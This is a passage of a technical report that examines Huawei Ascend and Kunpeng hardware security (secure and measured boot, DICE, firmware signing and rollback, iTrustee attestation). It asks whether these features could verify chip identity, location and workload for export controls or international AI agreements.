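# Security features documented for Huawei Ascend accelerators and Kunpeng servers, and their possible use for reporting chip identity, location and workload

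## What are Ascend and Kunpeng, and what must a chip do to report on itself?

Ascend is a family of chips for training and running AI models, made by the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company Huawei. Huawei calls these accelerators NPUs (neural processing units), and they compete with Nvidia's GPUs. An Ascend card needs a host, a server processor with an ordinary operating system that fetches data, starts jobs on the card and handles network traffic. In many of Huawei's systems, the host is a Kunpeng, one of Huawei's Arm-based server processors. Huawei sells the assembled products under the Atlas brand, from single plug-in cards to clusters of thousands of chips.

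Servers of this kind also contain a baseboard management controller, which Huawei calls the iBMC. Administrators use this small separate computer to switch the server on and off, read its sensors and replace its firmware (the low-level software stored on the hardware), even when the main operating system is down. An Atlas server with a Kunpeng host therefore has at least three computers with their own firmware, the NPU, the Kunpeng processor and the iBMC, and evidence about one is not by itself evidence about the others.

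Huawei launched the Ascend 310 in 2018 and the Ascend 910 in 2019, according to *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* by its rotating chairman, Eric Xu (2025). The later 910C is used in the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, a set of cabinets in which up to 384 chips work as one machine. Huawei said in September 2026 that it had deployed more than 1,000 such "supernodes", according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The current generation, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions that use the same die. The 950PR is for recommendation systems and processing prompts, and the 950DT is for training and generating answers. In the autumn of 2026, Xu said that Ascend 950 supernodes were in commercial use but those with the 950DT were still being tested, according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026).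 Huawei also rents out the chips through a cloud service. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gave its launch dates as 30 September in China and 30 November in other markets.

### Hashes, signatures and the first link in the chain

Huawei documents many security features for this hardware, and nearly all of them rely on hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, typically 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one, so matching hashes are good evidence that two files are identical. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer signs a message with a private key, which is kept secret, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly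 that message.

Software can use these tools to check other software, but something else has to check the first piece. This is the job of the root of trust, which consists of code and keys that the manufacturer fixes in the hardware and that nothing else on the machine verifies. openEuler's *Trusted Computing*, a manual page for the Linux distribution that Huawei started, describes the usual design, in which the root authenticates the next level, which authenticates the one above it, and so on up to the applications. If the root contains an error or deliberately gives false results, none of the later checks can be relied on.

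There are two ways to build the chain. In secure boot, each stage checks the signature on the next and runs it only if the check passes. In measured boot, each stage takes a hash of the next (a "measurement"), records it and runs the next stage regardless. The openEuler manual makes the same distinction for files that Linux opens after start-up, comparing measurement to an observer and enforcement to a security guard.

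The record has to survive whatever runs later, including malicious code. Designers therefore keep it in a register that software can extend but never overwrite. If R is the register's present value and m is the hash of the next stage, the new value is

R′ = H(R ∥ m),

where H is the hash function and ∥ means joining two strings end to end. A tampered stage can add further measurements. It cannot remove its own, because that would mean running H backwards. The standard home for such registers is a TPM (trusted platform module), a small security chip.

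Secure boot runs locally and produces no evidence that can be sent to a remote party, so an outside inspector needs measured boot as well. Secure boot also accepts anything the holder of the signing key has signed, and this includes old firmware with a known flaw unless the device blocks old versions.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) extends protection beyond start-up to running programs. It is an area of a processor and its memory, and the hardware stops the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) from reading or altering the code and data inside. Running workloads inside a TEE is called confidential computing. Xu called the Kunpeng 950 the first Kunpeng data-centre processor with confidential computing, but Huawei (2025), a security white paper with the same date as his speech, describes a method called virtCCA that offers confidential virtual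 machines on existing Arm servers. Xu presumably meant that the Kunpeng 950 is the first with support built into the hardware design.

### One attestation exchange, step by step

In remote attestation, a device sends a distant party signed evidence of its identity and software. The common terms come from *RFC 9334*, an architecture document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself, the verifier appraises that evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. A treaty inspectorate could well be both verifier and relying party, so "verifier" can refer to both roles.

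Besides the evidence, the verifier needs endorsements and reference values, according to a 2026 draft in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the device's attestation key, the private key that signs its reports. Reference values are the hashes that genuine, approved software should produce.

Suppose an inspectorate wants to know whether a certain accelerator runs approved firmware. In outline:

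1. During manufacture, the maker gives the chip a private attestation key, or a secret from which the chip derives one. The maker signs a certificate for the matching public key. Other certificates link this one to a root certificate, which the inspectorate already holds.
2. At start-up, the chip measures its firmware and stores the result, m.
3. The inspectorate sends a nonce, n, a random number that it has never used before.
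4. The chip signs n ∥ m with its attestation key and returns the signature together with m and the certificate.
5. The inspectorate checks that the certificates lead to the root, that the signature fits the public key, that the signed message contains this nonce, and that m is on its list of reference values.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which applies attestation to the review of funding applications, lists essentially the same checks for a processor's TEE. Each check prevents a different problem. Without the nonce, an owner could save a report made with approved firmware, load other firmware and send the old report again. Without the certificates, anyone could generate a key pair and claim to be an accelerator. Without reference values, the inspectorate would have an authentic hash but not know what software it represented.

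A successful exchange proves only that something holding the attestation key signed m after the inspectorate chose n. To conclude that this chip runs this firmware, one must also assume that the key has never left the chip and that the code that took the measurement reported the firmware accurately. The first assumption depends on physical security and the second mostly on the manufacturer.

### Identity, location and workload

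An outside party might want an accelerator to report its identity, location or workload. An identity report identifies the physical chip that produced it, so that an inspector can count chips and notice when one disappears. A location report gives the chip's whereabouts. A workload report describes what the chip is computing, such as whether it is training a model or running a finished one, or how many operations it has performed.

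Attestation comes closest to reporting identity, since the attestation key can belong to a single device. It does not establish location, because a firmware hash is the same in Shenzhen as in Kuala Lumpur. Location requires other evidence, such as signal timing or a site visit. Workload is also hard to report, because start-up measurements cover the firmware, but the workload arrives from the host afterwards and may change many times a day.

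American interest in such reports centres on smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia announced in late November 2026 that some cloud providers outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies which chips they hold and where (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require chipmakers to track advanced processors and notify the government of suspected diversion (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). The committee text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) applies to covered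 chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it would presumably not apply to an Ascend card that Huawei makes and sells inside China.

An agreement that counted only American chips would miss a large and growing number of Huawei chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026, or 28 percent of the total, while Nvidia shipped 678,000, or 34 percent, according to figures from the consultancy IDC in Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026).

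The main reason to want evidence from Chinese hardware is thus to verify treaties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues, with arms control as its precedent, that states may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can see that rivals are doing the same. Ordinary inspection is not enough, because an inspector in an AI data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes a permitted computation from a prohibited one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) gives this difficulty as a reason for new technical methods.

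This is why there is interest in hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in the chip or its firmware that help carry out a rule. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists trustworthy measurements of workload size or operating hours, as well as secure location reporting, which it suggests could begin with export controls and later support international agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification and enforcement methods, adds that an agreement must specify which chip types it tracks. Its analysis is purely technical and leaves out questions of sovereignty. For Ascend, those questions may well come first, since a foreign verifier would be asking for reports from chips that China developed partly to escape foreign control. The engineering is not ready either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*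 (2025) describes the whole field of AI verification as nascent.

### When the owner wants the report to be false

Huawei designed these features for cloud computing, not for the uses considered here. Its white paper starts with the concerns of cloud customers, who have no technical means of checking a provider's promise not to record data and cannot rule out abuse by administrators. The TEE on the Ascend chip is meant to protect model weights and user data from malicious users and from the people who run the host. In that setting, the customer wants a true report, Huawei has a commercial interest in supplying one, and only the machine's operator has a motive to cheat.

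In a governance report, the suspect is instead the owner of the machine, who is often also the customer, since a laboratory may run its own models on its own servers. The owner has the chip for years and can open it, probe it and destroy a few hundred more for practice. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges that TEE-based software for checking workloads would be fairly quick to deploy but probably not secure against sophisticated actors with unrestricted physical access, and notes that Nvidia does not claim such security for its own confidential computing. It still sees a use for such software in international settings while better hardware is in development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly concludes that TEE-based workload attestation on accelerators needs further research and development to meet the standard governance would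 need. It cites attacks that read secrets from power use and timing, and continued architectural flaws in TEEs that depend on TrustZone, the Arm feature behind Huawei's TEEs on Kunpeng.

A dishonest manufacturer is harder to guard against than a dishonest owner, because the manufacturer signs the firmware and certifies the keys. It could sign firmware that returns the expected hash while other code runs, or certify a key held in an ordinary computer instead of an accelerator. Every check in the attestation exchange would still pass. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a proposal for running AI safety tests inside TEEs, acknowledges that its method depends on trusted hardware providers. A bank that rents Ascend capacity can accept that dependence. A foreign government checking on Chinese laboratories could not simply assume that Huawei is honest, just as Beijing could not simply take Nvidia's word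 about American laboratories.

A TEE that hides a tenant's computation from the operator also hides it from an inspector, unless someone adds software inside the TEE to report on it.

How much of this a verifier could overcome depends on what Huawei is willing to do. If Huawei cooperates, presumably because Beijing has agreed to the rules, it can write new firmware, publish reference values, issue certificates to the verifier's specification and open its designs to inspection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends research into whether a firmware update alone could enable processors already in accelerators to take on a verification role. The verifier would then have to examine the new firmware and the hardware it runs on, because cooperation would not rule out cheating.

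If Huawei does not cooperate, the verifier can use only the keys in existing chips, any certificates and hashes Huawei has already published, and the functions that product manuals make available to customers. The owner must still take part, because someone with access to the machine has to run the commands. A feature that would be adequate with Huawei's help could be useless without it, for example if a chip holds a suitable key but no released software lets a customer request a signature from it.

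## How do Huawei's chips check their firmware and its updates?

A signed report is reliable only if nobody has replaced the firmware that produces it. Huawei protects that firmware on both Kunpeng and Ascend with values burned permanently into the chip and with signature checks at start-up. It documents these checks stage by stage for Kunpeng servers, but for Ascend it provides only a few sentences and some manuals for individual tools. Readers therefore have to infer a good deal about the Ascend NPU from the Kunpeng design.

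### From the eFuses to the operating system on Kunpeng

Kunpeng processors and Huawei's management controller chips each contain a hardware root of trust. According to Huawei's *Hardware RoT*, it holds a root public key and a root key, which Huawei programs in with eFuses, tiny links on the chip that an electric current can permanently burn out. The public key is for checking signatures and doesn't need to be secret. The root key is presumably secret, because Huawei lists key generation among the operations that rely on the root of trust. The processor also contains a hardware security module (HSM) with its own defences against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as power use, and against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs the chip to cause an error they can exploit.

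When power arrives, the management controller starts before the processor. Its BootROM, a program that is part of the silicon and that no update can change, uses the value in the eFuses to verify the firmware of a security core on the same chip, according to Huawei's *Secure Boot*. Further checks then proceed layer by layer as far as the server's BIOS, the firmware that prepares the hardware for an operating system. The processor has a second chain of its own:

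1. The processor's BootROM code, which Huawei calls BSBC, reads a root public key from the header of the next program, BaseBIOS. It hashes this key and compares the result with a hash in the eFuses.
2. If the two match, the BootROM verifies the signature of a level-2 certificate, and BaseBIOS may run.
3. BaseBIOS uses the level-2 certificate to check the signatures on the UEFI firmware (the main part of a modern BIOS) and on other boot firmware.
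4. The UEFI firmware initialises the hardware. It can then check the option ROMs, which are small programs stored on plug-in cards, and the loader that starts the operating system.

The eFuses need to hold only a short hash because the full key arrives with BaseBIOS. An attacker could write a different key into the header and sign a malicious BaseBIOS with it, but that key's hash would not match the one in the eFuses, and start-up would stop. The second level of keys is common in such designs. It lets a manufacturer lock the root private key away, sign routine releases with second-level keys, and replace a second-level key if it leaks.

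If a check fails at any stage, the next component does not run. If that component is BaseBIOS or the UEFI firmware, the server does not start. Huawei's description does not place the HSM's own firmware in this sequence, so it is unclear which stage checks it.

The checks in steps 1 to 3 are mandatory. Huawei leaves step 4 off by default, for compatibility with different operating systems, so a Kunpeng server verifies its firmware but will start any operating system unless the owner switches step 4 on. The owner can also import certificates into the BIOS, either Microsoft's or their own, to control whose operating systems will start.

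A similar choice applies to device drivers, including the Ascend driver, which usually run as modules inside the Linux kernel. In the version of Linux that Huawei supplies to its cloud customers, the kernel can check module signatures but does not require them by default. Huawei Cloud's *Secure Boot* explains that, to require signatures, an administrator has to add a setting to a start-up file and reboot.

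| Component | What checks it | Whose signature it needs | Can the owner turn the check off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaseBIOS | BootROM in the processor | Huawei's | No |
| UEFI firmware | BaseBIOS | Huawei's | No |
| Option ROMs and operating-system loader | UEFI firmware | That of any party whose certificate the BIOS holds | Yes; off by default |
| Kernel modules on Huawei Cloud's Linux | Linux kernel | That of any party whose key the kernel accepts | Yes; not enforced by default |

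Huawei's control thus does not extend to the operating system, which is sensible for a server that customers are supposed to own. As a result, a verifier who knows only that a Kunpeng server has started cannot infer anything about its operating system or the driver that sends work to the NPUs.

### What Huawei says about the Ascend chain

In its 2025 white paper, Huawei states that Ascend NPUs and management controllers have built-in hardware roots of trust, which support secure boot, firmware verification and key generation. It does not list the stages or explain which program checks which, or what an Ascend card does when a check fails. If one card in a multi-card server failed a check, the host would presumably find that card missing or out of service while the rest of the server kept running.

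The white paper's section on Ascend names BSBC, BaseBIOS, the HSM firmware and the iBMC software as components that have passed security certification. Nearly the same sentence appears in the Kunpeng documentation, where BSBC and BaseBIOS belong to the server processor, so the list may not describe the NPU's boot stages. Huawei may have used the same boot design in both chips, or it may only have reused the text. An inspectorate would need to find out which early on, because if Huawei only reused the text, it has published almost nothing about the first code that an Ascend chip runs.

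Huawei's *efuse-tool工具介绍*, a page about a small developer kit with an Ascend 310B chip, explains how a user can burn an eFuse field named "hboot2". The name suggests that the field relates to a second boot stage. The user first installs firmware and a driver from the tool's own package, restarts the device, checks that the field is still blank and burns it, then installs the firmware version they normally use. Huawei warns that burning the field is irreversible. It does not explain what the field controls, which could, for example, be which signing key the chip uses or whether it rejects old firmware. The page does show that this chip has eFuses that affect its boot process and that Huawei lets owners write one of them.

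### What a server can report about its own start-up

Besides secure boot, Kunpeng servers support measured boot. According to Huawei's *Trusted Boot*, the processor's hardware root of trust first verifies the signature on the BIOS, then hashes the BIOS and sends the hash to a TPM, which adds it to a register. The BIOS then does the same for the boot loader. Each component runs immediately after it is measured, because a long gap would give an attacker time to replace the measured code.

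A TPM has 24 such registers, which the standards call platform configuration registers (PCRs). According to Huawei's *Remote Attestation*, PCRs 0 to 7 usually record the boot process, and those from 8 upwards record the operating system, starting with the kernel. PCR 0 covers the BIOS and the code that takes the first measurement, PCR 2 covers the UEFI drivers, and PCR 7 covers the state of secure boot.

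A register can hold the result of several measurements. If a PCR starts at zero and the server extends it with the hash b and then the hash c, its final value is

H(H(0 ∥ b) ∥ c).

A verifier that knows b and c can recompute this value and compare the results. Changing the order or adding one driver changes the result, so the verifier needs either a complete list of what a proper start-up contains or a log from the server that it can check against the register.

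The verifier receives the register values in a signed report called a quote, which it checks like any other attestation report. On a Kunpeng host, it could learn from the quote which BIOS ran, whether the optional check on the operating system was on, and which kernel started. This partly makes up for Huawei's permissive default, because if an owner leaves step 4 off, a verifier can see that from PCR 7 and reject the machine.

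An owner could fake these measurements by soldering onto the wiring of the server board. The board's TPM records any hashes that reach it over those wires and cannot verify where they came from. The owner could therefore reset the TPM, send it the hashes of an approved start-up, and run a different operating system on the processor. The mandatory signature checks would still limit the firmware to versions signed by Huawei, but they would not restrict the operating system. Measurements that stay inside the processor are harder to fake. According to Huawei's *Measurement Startup*, the processor's HSM serves as the root of trust for Huawei's trusted execution environments and keeps the measurements of the relevant firmware in its own memory.

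Chinese customers can choose a domestic standard instead of the TPM. The TCM (trusted cryptography module) does a similar job using algorithms that China approves for commercial use. The TPCM (trusted platform control module) can also intervene. Huawei's *Trusted Computing 3.0* describes a TPCM that sits inside the management controller and works with a separate TCM chip. Since the controller powers on first, it can measure the BIOS and boot loader before the processor executes anything. While the server runs, an agent in the operating system sends further measurements to the controller. If a measurement does not match its baseline value, the TPCM can stop a process, block a module, disable processor cores or reboot the server. The same controller hardware can support all three standards, according to Huawei's *Kunpeng Trusted Computing Architecture*.

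The TPCM comes closer than any other boot feature to enforcing a rule, because it can stop a server from running software that is not on a list. In normal use, though, the list would reflect the security policy of the server's owner. Huawei's *Importance and Value of Trusted Computing* presents trusted computing as something that customers configure to their own requirements. An inspectorate would need to control the list and be able to tell whether the owner had taken back control. The agent is also a weak point, because it runs in an operating system that the owner administers.

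Huawei has released software for collecting these reports. Trusted Computing Group's *Huawei launches open-source Kunpeng Security Libraries project to enable trusted computing* describes how the software's attestation server gathers evidence from clients on many machines. A hub can relay reports from machines that have no direct connection to the server, which would suit an isolated data centre. The server can also extract reference measurements from a machine automatically and update them when the machine is upgraded. This is useful to an operator who wants to know whether anything has changed since a trusted technician set the machine up, but it would be a mistake for an outside inspector to rely on it, because the machine would be checked against whatever software its owner had installed. The project listed support for TCM, TPCM and DICE as future work.

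### How DICE turns firmware into a key

Huawei says that its Kunpeng processors, management controllers and Ascend NPUs all support the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a way of doing measured boot without a TPM. *Looking Forward*, a guide from the open-source UEFI firmware project TianoCore, presents DICE as a root of trust for an individual device. It suits accelerators and other components that have no security chip of their own. The standard comes from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, whose *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) includes DICE.

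A TPM signs a list of hashes with a key that stays the same whatever software runs. DICE instead makes the key depend on the software. Let S be a secret that exists only in one chip, and let F be the first piece of firmware that can change. At start-up, the BootROM computes

C = HMAC(S, H(F)).

HMAC is a keyed hash function, so anyone who has S can compute the result, but it looks like a random number to anyone else. The BootROM then blocks all access to S until the next restart, passes C to the firmware and starts the firmware. The firmware uses C as the seed for generating a key pair. The seed is always the same for the same chip and firmware, so the chip derives the same private key at every start and doesn't need to store it.

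Suppose an attacker replaces F with F′, which differs in one instruction. H(F′) is unrelated to H(F), so the BootROM computes a different C′, and the modified firmware derives a different private key. It cannot calculate the old key because that would require either S, which is inaccessible by the time the firmware runs, or C, which the BootROM never computed during this start-up. The modified firmware can still run unless secure boot stops it, but any report it signs will fail a check against F's public key.

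Further stages can continue in the same way. If Cᵢ is the secret that stage i receives, the next stage receives

Cᵢ₊₁ = HMAC(Cᵢ, H(Fᵢ₊₁)),

and stage i erases its own secret before it hands over. A change anywhere in the chain then alters every later key but no earlier one.

A legitimate update also changes the key, so a manufacturer's certificate for only the old key would become useless. The usual solution is to have two keys. The first stage, which is small and rarely changes, derives a long-lived identity key, which the manufacturer certifies. At each start-up, the first stage also derives a short-lived key for the firmware above it and signs a certificate containing that key and the firmware's hash. An update to the upper firmware then produces a new short-lived key and certificate, while the identity key stays the same. The verifier has to trust the first stage to record the hash correctly,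 which is a good reason to keep that stage short.

This is the standard scheme. Huawei mentions DICE but does not publish its formula, which firmware goes into each hash, or who certifies the keys. The root key in the eFuses is the most likely candidate for S, or for the value from which the chip derives S, but Huawei does not confirm this. Huawei also does not say whether each chip has a different root key, which would be necessary for using DICE to tell chips apart.

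A foreign verifier would also want to know how S gets into the chip. If the chip generates S itself and never discloses it, only the chip can derive the keys. But if Huawei generates S and burns it in, Huawei could keep a copy. Anyone with a copy can compute the keys the chip will derive from any given firmware, and so forge the chip's reports. The verifier would have to observe S being generated or burned in at the factory, or find another way to satisfy itself that no copy exists.

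### Signed packages and revoked keys

Owners update the firmware on Ascend cards from the host server. On an Atlas 800 training server, for example, an administrator logs in as root (the account with full control of the operating system), copies the firmware package to any directory, runs it with a "check" option and then installs it, according to Huawei Cloud's *Upgrading the Ascend NPU Firmware*. The driver has a separate package.

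These packages go through several checks that vary considerably in strength. The weakest is a SHA-256 checksum check when a driver package unpacks itself. Installer output on Huawei Cloud's troubleshooting page *NPU驱动升级失败如何解决?* shows this check passing. It detects a damaged download but not a deliberate change, because anyone who alters the package can also replace the checksum.

Huawei supplies the real signature in a separate file in the CMS format (Cryptographic Message Syntax, a standard container for signatures and certificates). A host program named Ascend Cert checks it. According to Huawei's *Signature Verification*, the user gives the program three files: the signature, the package and a certificate revocation list (CRL). In general, a check of this kind hashes the package, verifies the signature on the hash with the signer's certificate, traces that certificate back to a root that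 the program already trusts, and confirms that the certificate is not on the CRL. If the package passes, Ascend Cert prints that verification has succeeded.

If a signing key leaks, Huawei's certificate authority publishes a revocation list that revokes the certificate, and operators must then update their copies, according to Huawei's *MindCluster 6.0.0 ToolBox 用户指南* (2025), the manual for the toolbox that contains Ascend Cert. When an operator supplies a new list, Ascend Cert replaces the one on the server only if the new list is more recent. The tool remains in later versions, and Huawei's *Overview* still describes the same two functions.

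This check protects an honest operator from a malicious package but does little to stop a dishonest operator. Ascend Cert is an ordinary program on the host and the revocation list is an ordinary file in a system directory, so anyone with root access can skip the program or restore an old list. Unless the chip checks the signature again, the owner could install anything.

The chip itself probably does check its firmware. Secure boot on the NPU, as Huawei describes it, would mean little unless the chip verified its firmware at start-up, regardless of what the host had done. The error message in Huawei's *E30009 Package_Error_Verify_Package* is more specific evidence. It reports that a package's signature failed verification "on the device", and suggests either a memory error or tampering as the cause. The package is for the AI CPU, the general-purpose cores on an Ascend chip that handle operations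 unsuited to its matrix units. So the device itself verifies at least some of the software that the host sends, including after start-up.

How the chip handles revoked certificates is less clear. If the revocation list exists only on the host, someone with a leaked Huawei key could still sign firmware that an Ascend chip would accept, and a cooperative owner could install it. The management tool for Ascend devices, npu-smi, has a "revocate" setting, shown in the help text reproduced in Huawei's *配置功能帮助*, a manual for edge devices. The name suggests that a chip can keep some record of revoked keys, but the help text doesn't explain the setting. Even if the chip can keep such a record, an administrator has to run the command.

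### Can an owner go back to old firmware?

If Huawei added a reporting function in a new firmware version, owners who disliked it could reinstall the previous version, whose signature would normally still be valid.

Hardware can prevent a chip from loading older firmware with known flaws. The manufacturer gives each release a security version number, and the chip keeps a counter in eFuses. At start-up, the BootROM rejects firmware whose security version number is lower than the counter. After a successful update that fixes a serious flaw, the chip burns more eFuses to raise the counter, and no later command can lower it.

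Huawei Cloud's *Before You Start* has an instruction that sounds like such a rule for bare-metal Ascend servers (physical machines that a customer rents whole). Users who reinstall the NPU driver or firmware can install only the current version or a later one. The page mentions no counter or other mechanism, and the instruction may only describe what Huawei Cloud supports, or a check in the installer.

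Huawei's support note *驱动和固件版本回退失败,报错The software signature verification failed* (February 2024) describes a customer who could not return to an earlier driver and firmware because the older software uses a different signature mode from the current one. Huawei tells the customer to install version 22.0.3 or later, enable the older mode with an npu-smi command and repeat the rollback, firmware first and driver second. The installation evidently includes a signature check, but Huawei also provides a setting that lets an older package pass it.

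At least some Ascend products allowed downgrades in 2024, with Huawei's help and a command available to the owner. The note does not rule out a minimum-version counter that Huawei raises only after serious flaws, since the chip would still accept any version above the minimum. Newer chips may be stricter. Still, a verifier should assume that an Ascend owner can downgrade the firmware until Huawei documents a mechanism that prevents this or someone tries it on a current-generation chip and fails.

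Attestation reduces the rollback problem but does not remove it. A verifier that requests a report while the old firmware is running will see the old hash, or under DICE a certificate for the wrong key, and can reject it. But the owner could run the old version for a month and restore the new one before the next request. On the host, a quote from a TPM that follows the current standard includes a count of restarts, which would reveal the switch. Huawei's white paper mentions no comparable count for the NPU, so a verifier might have to send requests often enough that the owner had no time to switch versions.

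### Who holds the keys

The root public key is permanent, so only Huawei, which holds the matching private key, can authorise firmware for the mandatory stages on Kunpeng, and presumably on Ascend. A valid signature shows that the code came from Huawei, but not what the code does. Huawei could sign firmware that counts training operations correctly, firmware that reports half the true count, or firmware that doesn't count them at all, and all three signatures would be valid.

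Only Huawei can therefore add a reporting function that the owner cannot remove. Anyone can write a monitoring program for the host, but the customer controls the host's operating system and can modify the program or the driver beneath it. To get reports from the boot firmware without Huawei's consent, a government would have to steal a signing key or find a flaw in the boot chain, and neither could be the basis for an agreement.

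Huawei lets customers use their own keys in some places, but no customer key that it documents can be used to check the NPU's boot firmware. Customer certificates in the Kunpeng BIOS apply only to option ROMs and the operating system. An inspectorate could have the owner import the inspectorate's certificate and turn on the optional check, so that the host would start only an operating system the inspectorate had signed. The owner could later turn the check off, but PCR 7 would show the change.

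The nearest equivalent on Ascend concerns custom operators, which are mathematical functions that customers write for the chip. The npu-smi help text in Huawei's manual for edge devices lists three settings whose names refer to security verification of custom operators, one to enable it, one for its mode and one for a certificate. An administrator can apparently load a certificate and choose whether the chip requires signatures. A related command in Huawei's *查询AI CPU算子免权签持久化开关模式* shows whether an exemption from signature checks for AI CPU operators persists, although the device in the example does not support the query. These settings affect the code that customers run on the chip and do not switch off secure boot. Huawei documents no setting that switches it off for the mandatory stages. Despite its name, "key-manage" is not relevant here. It starts and stops a key-management service, as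 Huawei's *Configuring Certificates* shows.

Some other hardware can use an owner's key to check firmware at a lower level. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare had the hash of its signing key added to the eFuses of its Arm servers, which use processors from the American firm Ampere, so that the hardware verifies UEFI firmware with Cloudflare's key. Huawei's instructions for one of its network cards describe a similar function, off by default, that lets a customer load a public key and have the card check the customer's own firmware against it. Huawei therefore already knows how to build such a feature, and its absence from the documented Ascend boot chain is probably a product decision.

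With Huawei's agreement, a verifier could get a similar result on existing Kunpeng processors without changing the eFuses. Huawei could issue a level-2 certificate to a joint body, which would sign firmware that both sides had examined. Going by the published description, the BootROM would accept this firmware. But it would also still accept Huawei's other certificates, so Huawei could privately sign a second version and give it to a favoured customer. Requiring two signatures would prevent this only if the BootROM enforced the rule, and nobody can change the BootROM in existing chips. On those chips, the verifier would have to detect the second version from its measurements and rely on whichever Huawei code took them.

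## What does iTrustee do on a Kunpeng server?

Secure and measured boot cover the software a server starts with. Some Kunpeng servers also have a trusted execution environment (TEE) for small programs and can produce signed reports about these programs at any time. The programs run under iTrustee, a small operating system Huawei wrote for Arm's TrustZone.

### Two worlds on one processor

TrustZone divides a processor into a normal world, which runs Linux and ordinary programs, and a secure world, which runs sensitive ones. According to Huawei's *Principles of the Kunpeng TrustZone Technology*, the two worlds take turns on the same hardware, and each has its own memory and cache. A core can access secure memory only while running in the secure world. A hardware device can belong permanently to the secure world or move between the two.

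Software in the normal world switches to the secure world by executing a special instruction, the secure monitor call. Firmware with higher privileges than either operating system then saves the normal world's state and restores the secure world's.

TrustZone provides this separation, but *PDRIMA* (2025), a proposal for checking secure-world software while it runs, points out that TrustZone alone does not provide complete secure boot, runtime integrity protection or remote attestation. The manufacturer has to build these, so on Kunpeng they depend on iTrustee and the firmware that loads it.

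Huawei first used iTrustee on phones. Huawei (2021), written for a security evaluation of version 5.0, describes it running on Mate and P series handsets, where it supported mobile payments, file encryption and copy protection for video. Copy protection is the closest of these to a governance use because the device's owner is the likely attacker. The same document divides iTrustee into a kernel, an agent that exchanges messages with the normal world, a framework that manages running tasks, and drivers for trusted devices. According to Huawei's *Kunpeng BoostKit for Confidential Computing TrustZone Kit*, iTrustee had been used commercially on phones for nearly a decade and had more than 100 million users. For servers, Huawei adapted it to multiple processors and many cores, and let administrators choose the size of its memory.

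Many Kunpeng servers don't have iTrustee. According to Huawei's *Introduction*, standard models lack the full TrustZone Kit, which contains iTrustee and its supporting software, and buyers must select a configuration with the kit when they order. An inspectorate therefore could not assume that the Kunpeng hosts already in Chinese data centres can run iTrustee.

### How an ordinary program calls a trusted application

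A program that runs under iTrustee is called a trusted application (TA). A client application running on Linux requests services from the TA. A payment app, for instance, might keep its screens and network code in the client and only its signing key in the TA.

On the Linux side, the client needs a library, a background process and a kernel driver, according to Huawei's *System Architecture*. The client calls a library function and gives the identifier of the TA it needs. The driver carries the request into the secure world, along with any memory the client shares. iTrustee passes the request to the TA, and the result returns by the same route.

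Linux therefore starts every such exchange and carries every message. It cannot change the TA's code, but it can withhold or delay a request, or supply false data.

### Who may load a trusted application

iTrustee checks a TA's signature before running it, and by default the developer's certificate has to come from Huawei. Huawei's *Applying for a TA Developer Certificate in a Debugging Environment* describes the procedure:

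1. The developer generates a 4,096-bit RSA key pair and writes a configuration file with the TA's name, its UUID (a long number that serves as a unique identifier) and the memory it needs.
2. The developer emails the configuration file and a certificate request to Huawei.
3. If Huawei approves, it returns a certificate and a signed version of the configuration file.
4. The developer compiles the program, and the signing tools in the iTrustee software development kit (SDK) package it using the signed configuration and the developer's private key.

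That email includes neither the source code nor the compiled program. Huawei approves a name and a memory allowance, so its certificate for a TA is not evidence that anyone at Huawei has examined what the TA does.

Emailing Huawei is too slow for cloud operators who create TAs on demand. They can import their own certificate and sign TAs themselves, according to Huawei's *TA Certificate Import*. After the import, ordinary TAs with Huawei-issued certificates no longer load, but system TAs still work. Huawei still decides who may do this, because the import tool contains a TA that needs a Huawei certificate. Customers must sign a disclaimer before applying for that certificate, according to Huawei's *TA Level-2 Certificate Import*.

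An inspectorate could use this function to restrict a server to TAs it had signed, if the owner agreed to import the inspectorate's certificate. The inspectorate would also have to keep the import tool from the owner, since anyone with the tool could presumably import a different certificate. If the owner holds the certificate, the owner can sign any TA, and an outsider has to rely on measurements of the code.

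### How iTrustee attests a trusted application

Two keys support the measurements. The Kunpeng processor's hardware protects the attestation identity key (AIK), which only iTrustee can use, according to Huawei's white-paper page *Remote Attestation of TAs*. iTrustee generates the second key, the attestation key (AK). In the simplest arrangement, the AIK signs the AK, and the verifier checks the AIK against a certificate from Huawei.

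A request passes through the following components, most of which appear in Huawei's *Remote and Local Attestation*:

1. The RA Client, a program on the verifier's own computer, sends a nonce and the UUID of the TA to be measured.
2. The RA Service, an ordinary Linux program on the Kunpeng server, receives the request and hands it to the quoting library.
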